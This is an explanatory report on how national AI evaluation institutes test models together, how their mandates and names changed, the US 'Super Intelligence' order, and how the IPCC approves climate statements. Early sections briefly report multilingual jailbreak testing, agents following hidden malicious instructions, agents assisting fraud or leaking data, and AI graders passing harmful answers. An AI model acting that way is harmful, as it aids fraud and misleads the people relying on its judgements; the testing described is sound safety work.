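Singapore led the next exercise in the months up to February 2025. The nine members other than the US centre translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English.

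A third AI model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades. The model and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

These percentages understate the problem. Japan's institute published a full comparison for 400 answers from one of the models. Human annotators found 81 of them unacceptable. The AI grader caught 41 of those and passed the other 40, often because an answer opened with a warning before giving the harmful content. A tester who relied on the grader alone would have reported a failure rate of 10%, compared with the annotators' 20%. For the other model, the grader caught 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. The annotators could also see the grader's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

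Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Institutes can also disagree about what counts as failing the same test. One prompt asked for help with copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so supplying the text would not have broken Canadian law.

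### Agents

The network's largest exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. The US centre was again absent, although the cyber tests used software it had written. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands of work.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of the tasks. In one case the graders treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

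Canada's institute found that both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The annotators expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

UK AISI led the cyber strand. It ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, using two open models, labelled E and F, and two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder ones). The institutes agreed on a common set-up and then divided up the settings to vary:

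| What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Puzzle set, from Intercode to Cybench | Model E fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, Model F from 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Prompt, with two more structured versions (Intercode) | Model E fell to 62.0% and 62.8%, Model F to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Temperature (randomness of the output), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%; Model F barely changed |
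| Limit on text processed, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost none for Model E on Cybench |
| Attempts at each task, from 5 to 10 | The average became hardly any more certain |

A fuller statistical analysis found no significant effect from the prompts, so those drops may be partly luck. The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting, so quoting a "success rate at hacking" without naming the test can mislead.

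Faulty test environments also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

South Korea and Singapore followed up with a joint test of whether AI agents leak sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes the test.

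### British and American joint work

The British and American institutes have also tested commercial models together. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted their joint test of an Anthropic model among the first real signs of collaboration between institutes. In 2026 the two institutes published a paper on how to analyse test logs, and the network's guidance refers other evaluators to it.

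Work on methods is easier to sustain than joint testing, because a joint test of an unreleased model requires both institutes to have the model at the same time. UK AISI went 17 days without new American models in September 2026, which made such a test impossible during that period, but institutes can continue working on a paper about logs during that sort of dispute.

### What the members agreed on in 2026

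In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the test;
- choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it in normal use;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
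- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give uncertainty estimates and make tests realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of this, but outsiders can still use the list to hold an institute to account. For instance, the public can't repeat the US centre's confidential tests of American models.

The members left five questions open. They did not settle whether every evaluation needs a *risk model*, an account of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. They also did not decide what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

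Some institutes have since proposed answers. France's institute suggested starting with the decision a test is meant to inform, and running cheap tests before expensive ones. Canada's institute argued in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* for giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.

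The July guidance from the network (NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is more practical and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. Its recommendations include doing a small trial run first, keeping full logs, and checking an AI grader against human judgements, all of which address problems from the joint exercises.

It also recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Evaluators explore with a handful, refine their prompts on most of the rest (70–80% is the suggested starting point), and use the remainder only for the final score. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Each score will vary by about 5 points through luck, and the best of the ten will average about 58%. A tester who reports that score exaggerates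 the model's ability by about 8 points, even without cheating. On new questions, the same prompt would average 50%.

The guidance does not cover agents in depth, and it leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Most of the tests behind the alarming findings of 2026, including those run on simulated company networks, fall into these categories. The members plan to work on agents next.

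### Agreement on measurement and agreement on risk

In 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to develop shared approaches to interpreting tests. The 2026 guidance does not cover interpretation, the subject governments are most likely to disagree on.

Suppose two governments accept that a model succeeds in 80% of attempts to break into a certain kind of network. If one expects ten serious attempts a year and the other expects a thousand, the first will prepare for 8 break-ins and the second for 800. They may also disagree about how much damage a break-in does and how much damage is tolerable. Testing the model can't settle these disagreements, so the unresolved question about risk models matters more than the one about report templates.

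Shared methods can also spread mistakes. The pilot exposed the fault in Singapore's mathematics score because the three teams had set up their tests differently. If all three had used the same faulty software, they might have agreed on 89.9% and taken the agreement as confirmation. The network therefore needs some members to keep building their own tests, even though this makes results harder to compare.

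An agreement on method may last longer than an agreement on risk because governments can sign it for different reasons. The UK's AI minister presented the network as a way to build trust. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Americans said their participation was meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both governments could sign the same eight points. An administration that wanted fewer rules would have found it much harder to sign a joint statement that AI might cause a catastrophe, whereas a promise to keep good logs commits nobody to a policy. The United States stayed in the network after its change of government in January 2025, although it did not take part in two of the exercises.

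The detailed advice goes out of date quickly, however. In the 2025 agent exercise, extra computing budget stopped helping before 1 million tokens, but by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million. Testing the newer model with a fixed limit based on the earlier result would have badly underestimated its abilities. The advice to check where extra budget stops helping would have worked for both.

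### China and the other absentees

The network has no member from Latin America or the Middle East, and Kenya is the only one from Africa. India, which hosted an AI summit in February 2026, isn't a member either. China is the most important absentee, and the US centre tests Chinese models without Chinese participation.

China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies formed in 2025. The main official document on risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised a year later. The revised version lists loss of human control as a risk.

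China is also building international bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a state research academy launched an initiative in July 2026 to pool evaluation methods and test sets across countries. That same month, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Some participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

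The same participants noted that Chinese AI law uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. China and the network's members therefore describe the risks in some of the same terms, but they have no joint programme for measuring them. Participants thought distrust between the United States and China might lead them to set separate standards for AI agents.

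Some exchange happens unofficially. The American think tank CNAS (2024) published a document on testing military AI that came out of nearly two years of talks among academics. Earlier meetings in the series also included former officials, with delegations from the United States, China and elsewhere. Participants in the 2026 dialogue saw more promise for governments in narrow subjects, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download.

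## How names and mandates decide which risks are studied

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised to study bias and misinformation. In February 2025 the renamed AI Security Institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Because a government sets its institute's mandate, it can change official knowledge in this way without disputing any finding.

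A change of mandate matters most for interpreting what an institute doesn't report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model gives much worse advice to some groups of people. Suppose also that an institute testing for this fault would find and publish it 70% of the time if it existed, and would never report it by mistake. If that institute publishes nothing, the reader should lower the estimate to about 23%. If bias is outside the institute's mandate, the lack of a report is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Readers who haven't noticed the change of mandate will be wrongly reassured when the institute reports no bias.

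### Three new names in 2025

The British change came just after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the UK and the US had refused to sign a statement on AI ethics. The government said "security" reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The mandate no longer included bias or freedom of speech. Crime became more prominent, and the institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Cyberattacks and biological weapons remained priorities, as they had been since Bletchley.

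In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for regulation and censorship. The centre's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that would burden American companies. In July the AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The recommendation concerned NIST's general guidance rather than the centre's tests, but it showed which topics the administration no longer wanted the agency to treat as risks.

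The American government dropped some questions about bias and took up others. Kraus notes that Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to warn against "ideological bias" in AI, a phrase the administration has repeated since. The centre's score for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party also measures political slant.

The network of national institutes removed "safety" from its name in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) quotes the official reason, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, with an emphasis on jointly developing testing and evaluation methods. The announcement did not name any risk that the network would stop studying, and the new name described the members' existing work on test methods.

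### Whether the work changed

An institute's name and its research can change independently. Published work is the best evidence outsiders have of what an institute studies, though it is incomplete because both the British and American bodies keep some results secret.

| Change | Published work before | Published work after | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, February 2025 | Tests of cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards | The same areas, plus effects on society such as emotional dependence | Narrower mandate, little visible change in testing |
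| US centre, June 2025 | Joint tests of American models with the UK | Detailed evaluations of Chinese models, including political slant | Different models and some new questions |
| The network, December 2025 | Joint tests in several languages and of AI agents | Points of agreement and guidance on testing | Mostly the label |
| US centre, autumn 2026 | Model evaluations and draft guidance | A draft on uplift studies and a guide to handling incidents | The label |

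The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the change of name, still covered the abilities a model would need to escape human control. Some of its charts span the change, but this is only modest evidence of continuity, because a few of the earliest results are for models that predate the institute and must have been tested later. The institute and its partners also announced funding for alignment research a year after "safety" was dropped from the name, which is stronger evidence. Continuity in research on bias is harder to judge, because the institute may have abandoned planned tests it had not yet published without anyone outside noticing.

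The American centre's public work changed much more in 2025, when it shifted its detailed reports to Chinese models. It still examined many of the same technical questions, so the main change was which models' weaknesses it publicized.

Most of the evidence suggests that the 2026 change was only a change of name. The centre's listed duties still include those it took on in 2025. By the day after the president's order, NIST had changed the title of its main AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*, but the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Only a few months have passed, though, and a shift in research would take longer to appear.

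### Retreat or useful narrowing

Kraus treats the British and American changes as part of a wider political retreat. The 2023 code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, covered tests for biological threats and self-replicating models, but the group's 2025 statement on AI doesn't contain the word "safety". In Paris, Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety". Kraus attributes the retreat to the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and the technology's growing record of success.

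Governments had their own commercial reasons to talk less about danger, so the American election can't explain all of the change. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before Trump won. The French company Mistral had raised €105 million that June, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company.

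Dropping disputed topics from an institute's mandate could protect the rest of its work. If an institute works on both bias and bioweapons, a government that dislikes the work on bias may also shut down the work on bioweapons. Kraus reports a belief in some Republican circles that "safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched the Biden administration's views on race and gender.

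There are also practical arguments for a narrow mandate. Testers can observe whether a model takes control of a test network, but a test for misinformation requires someone to decide which statements are misleading, and many people would rather a government didn't do that. A small staff can also do better work on four subjects than on ten. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope too.

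The view that the mandate narrowed fits Britain fairly well. UK AISI kept most of its visible safety research, and by autumn 2026 the Cabinet Office was again writing about "loss of control". The narrowing still had a drawback, since other regulators can examine bias in products already on sale but don't have the institute's agreements with developers. Those who worry most about bias can fairly complain that the public body with the best access no longer focuses on it.

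The American case looks more like a retreat, mainly because the government added a duty to defend American companies against foreign regulation. That duty could make a cyber test less accurate, because an alarming result about an American model might support a foreign regulator's case. Dropping bias from the mandate doesn't affect the accuracy of such a test.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, and the White House published it as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had tried out the name "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super"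 won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

The order says that American technology now far exceeds what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence", and that it represents "a new era of Super Intelligence". It cites no test for whether a system counts as Super Intelligence.

Federal departments must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any setting the order covers, according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical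 records unchanged.

The order doesn't change any statute or the wording of existing regulations, contracts and grants. It uses the definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. An email filter that predicts which messages are spam would fit this definition, so it is "Super Intelligence" in a federal report, although Congress still calls it artificial intelligence.

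The change still creates work for organisations that deal with the government. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that they will have to manage two vocabularies, because federal documents may use "SI" while state laws, contracts and company policies use "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, raises the same problem for international standards. A company could comply with both sets of documents, but its lawyers would have to check each time whether the two terms covered the same systems.

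The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any changes to the existing definition of AI. There is no public sign that he met the deadline, though he may have sent the president a draft privately. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published eight days after the deadline, still gave the borrowed definition and mentioned no replacement. A proposed definition would not change the statutes unless Congress passed it.

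The new term's missing definition matters more than the slogan. If the term is defined broadly, the law will stay roughly the same apart from the name. A narrow definition, limited to systems that outperform people, could remove ordinary software from laws that now cover it, unless those laws also kept the old term. A body such as CAISSI might then have to decide which models qualify, and tests could help it do so.

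### Uneven compliance

By early December officials had mostly complied, according to Giella, but some of the largest departments were using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, the State Department called the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their descriptions. The full name of one project, MAESTRO, includes "Multi-agent AI Expert".

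Agencies made more slips in the first weeks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that the Pentagon announced a project in the old terms one day after the order. The Federal Trade Commission incorrectly wrote "superintelligence" as one word. Recent press releases from the health department did not use the new language, though the National Institutes of Health, part of that department, put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres.

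Changing thousands of web pages takes time, and the order exempts older documents, so none of this looks like organised resistance. Open refusal came from outside the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would also keep it, except for models at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence.

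Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that some companies planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government, while others didn't expect the term to spread further. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

The president has called people who use the old term "the enemy". Newsroom America reports a worry that the new term could become a test of political loyalty, and recalls that the administration barred the Associated Press from some White House events after the agency declined to adopt "Gulf of America". Foucault's "regime of truth" includes the way a society sanctions statements, and this is an unusually direct example. An official who writes "SI" may be obeying or avoiding trouble, so the term's spread through government documents is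 not evidence that officials think it fits the technology.

### Why experts object to the term

In ordinary technical use, *superintelligence* means an intellect, usually hypothetical, that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. A model can beat experts at chess or at hacking a test network without meeting that standard. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the government's term more aspirational than accurate. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, makes the older complaint that the language around AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice.

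Guy Zidkia, the founder of mylo AI, defended the new name to Giella, saying that it acknowledges the direction in which the technology is already moving. He may be right about the direction, but a name based on where a technology is heading is a poor name for everything that exists today, especially since the legal definition includes spam filters.

The order's claim that America has "Super Intelligence" is ambiguous. It is trivially true if the term has only its legal meaning. If the term has its usual meaning, the order is making a disputed claim about how capable today's systems are, and the government has not published a test to support it. Most readers will never look up section 9401(3), so they may think the order makes this stronger claim, which the legal definition does not support.

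The double meaning also confuses arguments about risk. In the same week as the *Newsweek* article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the usual sense of the word, this would stop companies from building something more capable than any human expert, but under the federal definition it would ban the software that sorts the Senate's email. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. An official who has just approved an SI tool for scheduling meetings could reasonably fail to see why he is worried.

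The federal definition of Super Intelligence covers every model CAISSI has tested, from the weakest to the strongest. This is a particular problem for CAISSI because its job is to measure how capable models are. If a developer built a system that surpassed the best human minds in almost every field, the centre would need a different term to distinguish it from weaker models.

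## How the IPCC turns climate research into agreed statements

An official IPCC statement about the climate takes years to produce because scientists have to find support for it in published research and governments then have to accept its wording. In 1995, the IPCC's member governments were willing to call human influence on the climate only "discernible". In August 2021, they approved the sentence "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

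### One assessment cycle

At the start of each cycle, the member governments elect a bureau of 34 people, mostly scientists, to run it. The bureau's co-chairs lead three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it.

Governments next settle what each report will cover, before any writing begins. Experts and officials draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the governments then agree on the outline, a schedule and a budget. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observations of IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes delegates testing single terms for their political effect. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" in an outline.

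Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the bureau chooses the authors, who are volunteers. Under the IPCC's own rules (IPCC, 2013), author teams should reflect the range of scientific views and normally include at least two people from developing countries. Authors must point out competing views that have significant scientific support.

Outside experts review the first draft, usually for eight weeks. Experts and governments review the second, and each government sends one combined set of comments. The authors answer the comments in writing, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers, so readers can check how the authors handled an objection.

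The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries. They cited more than 14,000 publications and received over 78,000 review comments, about 330 for each author. The full report has about 2,400 pages and the summary for policymakers about 30. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) reports from interviews that authors know hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter. Most of the political effort therefore goes into the summary.

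Governments *approve* the summary line by line, but they only *accept* the chapters as a whole, as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account. The cover of the full report has to carry the words "not approved in detail". Governments have therefore agreed to the wording of little more than 1% of the report's pages, which news stories often leave out when they announce that 195 governments have agreed to an IPCC report.

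### How delegates agree on a sentence

An approval session usually takes a week, or two weeks online. The authors sit on a podium and defend each sentence while delegates ask for changes. Delegates are supposed to argue about clarity, accuracy, balance and relevance to policy. De Pryck finds that most of their comments make the summary clearer, although some serve a national interest.

If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, the chair can send them to the back of the room with the authors for an informal "huddle". If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The wording either group settles on goes back to the full meeting, which treats it as agreed once nobody asks to speak.

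When delegates cannot agree on a sentence, they can delete it or record the disagreement. The IPCC principles require the panel to make every effort to reach consensus and to record differing views on request. Few governments want to be named in a footnote, so they usually put their reservations in the minutes, which hardly anyone reads.

According to a Live Science explainer, the authors can veto any text they consider inaccurate. De Pryck, however, writes that governments can change a statement without the authors' consent only if they are ready for severe criticism, but that the authors come under heavy pressure to compromise. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write a 2014 summary, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two camps reached agreement the next day.

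The authors can veto a sentence that the chapters don't support, but they can't make governments keep a supported one. Suppose a chapter finds that policy A cuts emissions twice as fast as policy B, and a country committed to B objects. The authors would block "B is faster", but the country's delegates may well get "both policies can reduce emissions" into the summary, which is true but gives a minister almost no help in choosing between them.

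### Calibrated language

The IPCC gives its authors fixed words for uncertainty. Under its 2010 guidance, authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of *confidence* on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

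Robust evidence with high agreement gives the highest confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the lowest. Authors have to use judgement for the combinations in between, because no formula converts the ratings into a confidence level. For example, thirty studies might all find that a region is getting drier. If all thirty rely on the same satellite record, an error in that record would affect all their results, so the authors might rate the agreement high but the evidence only medium.

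When authors can put a probability on a finding, they use the *likelihood* scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

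The ranges overlap on purpose, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A government that approves a statement rated "very likely" has accepted that its probability is at least 90%, whereas the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration did not agree to any probability.

The IPCC's fixed terms for likelihood help only if readers understand them. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public took "very likely" to mean something much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could see the IPCC's scale. Printing the numbers next to the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

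### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's best-known use of this vocabulary concerns the human role in global warming.

| Year | Claim | Stated probability | Evidence that had become available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence on climate | None | First good matches between the observed pattern of warming and the one models predicted |
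| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90%, on the scale then in use | A longer record, reconstructions of the past 1,000 years, and models that couldn't reproduce recent warming from natural causes alone |
| 2007 | The same claim, now "very likely" | Above 90% | Signs of human influence in the oceans and on every continent except Antarctica |
| 2013 | Humans were "extremely likely" the dominant cause of warming since about 1950 | At least 95% | Further signs in the water cycle, snow and ice, and sea level |
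| 2021 | Humans have "unequivocally" warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None; a statement of fact | Another decade of warming, better observations and newer models |

Most of this evidence comes from comparing patterns. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom, but greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Balloons and satellites have recorded the second pattern. Researchers also run climate models twice, once with only natural influences such as volcanoes and the sun, and once with human emissions added. Only the runs with emissions reproduce the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

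Between 2001 and 2013, the maximum chance of error allowed by the wording fell from about one in three to one in twenty. These figures are expert judgements rather than direct results of a calculation. The authors generally chose a weaker term than their statistical tests alone would have justified, to allow for errors the models might share.

The claim changed across the five statements, so they don't form a single scale of confidence. In 2001, 2007 and 2013 the IPCC gave a probability that humans, or their greenhouse gases, had caused *most* of the recent warming. The "unequivocal" sentence of 2021 is about whether humans have warmed the planet at all, which is easier to establish. A few lines later, the 2021 report gives a best estimate of 1.07°C for human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C, compared with 1.06°C of measured warming. It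 estimates that natural causes added or subtracted at most about 0.1°C. The evidence that humans caused most of the warming was therefore also very strong by 2021, but "unequivocal" was not the next level above "extremely likely", because it described the weaker claim.

Governments helped choose the first of these words, "discernible". At the 1995 session in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker language, and delegates considered a long list of adjectives before settling on that one. The lead author Ben Santer afterwards revised the underlying chapter to address review comments and make it consistent with the summary. The physicist Frederick Seitz then accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting its own peer review. The IPCC's rules still allow an accepted chapter to be changed to match the summary. It is odd to correct a chapter to fit its summary, even when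 the science holds up, as it did in Santer's case.

### What approval does to the text

The approval of the first assessment in 1990 nearly collapsed. Hughes reports that the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted the benefits to farming mentioned, and the final night ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at each other from the podium.

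The most closely studied dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, over the summary on ways to limit climate change. The draft grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income countries, which include China. The 1992 climate treaty had instead divided countries into developed ones, which were to act first, and developing ones, which had lighter duties. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several didn't want a new grouping in a document they had all approved. The delegates cut the material from the summary, but it stayed in the full report.

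Delegates also cut most of a passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter it summarized, wrote afterwards that they agreed to the passage only after deleting almost 75% of it. According to De Pryck, some authors felt that policymakers had written the summary that was meant for them.

Hughes's work makes the Berlin session harder to judge. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%. For many developing countries, the approval session is the best chance to challenge how those authors framed the problem. The emissions figures in Berlin were accurate, but the data did not require grouping countries by present income. Emissions per person, or total emissions since 1850, would have made different countries look responsible.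 Delegates could have asked for several groupings side by side, which would have met the objection and given readers more information.

The Berlin session was unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compared drafts with final texts and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. It found that summaries shrank mainly where governments could not agree on a politically sensitive subject. In the one summary the study followed from start to finish, its authors made most of the changes in response to written comments, before the approval session opened.

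Length is a poor measure of what was left out, though. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* recounts that during the approval of the 2023 synthesis summary, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out.

The geographer Mike Hulme, who edited a 2022 critical study of the IPCC with De Pryck, makes the more basic objection that seeking consensus can hide legitimate disagreement. He argues that an assessment could earn authority by showing where experts differ and why. Hulme and others have also proposed moving the most contested political questions into separate processes outside government control. Governments would then be unable to delete the answers, though they could ignore them much more easily.

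### Does approval bind governments?

Defenders of government approval value it mainly because governments find it hard to disown a text they have agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". In theory, a delegate who accepted a sentence in an IPCC session can't dismiss it in treaty negotiations a month later.

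Governments that approve an IPCC report can still disown it. In 2018, United States delegates joined the approval of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement put in the minutes that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At that year's climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report. Their earlier approval at most made this position awkward, since each of them had allowed every sentence through.

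Governments' ownership of the summaries has been more useful to people outside government. De Pryck notes that campaign groups cite the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where they can point out that the defendant state agreed to the text.

The criticism that government approval dilutes IPCC summaries is strongest when it concerns omissions. A hostile government can make a summary vaguer or shorter, but the authors' veto and the published chapters make it hard to insert a falsehood. Readers can therefore strongly trust a firm statement that survives approval, but they can infer almost nothing from a subject's absence.

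### The timetable dispute

Governments can also delay a report without disputing its content. Since 2024 they have failed six times to agree when the three main reports of the seventh assessment should appear. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three by 2028, in time for the second *global stocktake*, the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

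In October 2026, delegates meeting in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules, described in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would finish the reports in September or October 2028, and the others in February or July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Even the fastest schedule would deliver only the physical science report by then. The other two reports would arrive just in time for the political phase, which ends at a climate summit late that year. The bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, so the worry about haste is reasonable, even if there are other motives behind it.

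Because the IPCC decides by consensus, countries that prefer a later date may get it by default if they keep objecting. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reported a warning from Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026. In early December, governments postponed the decision until a meeting in Singapore in March.

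The dispute extended to the budget because some countries thought certain spending plans favoured a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. Governments avoided that with a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* put the partial budget at $11.7 million. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

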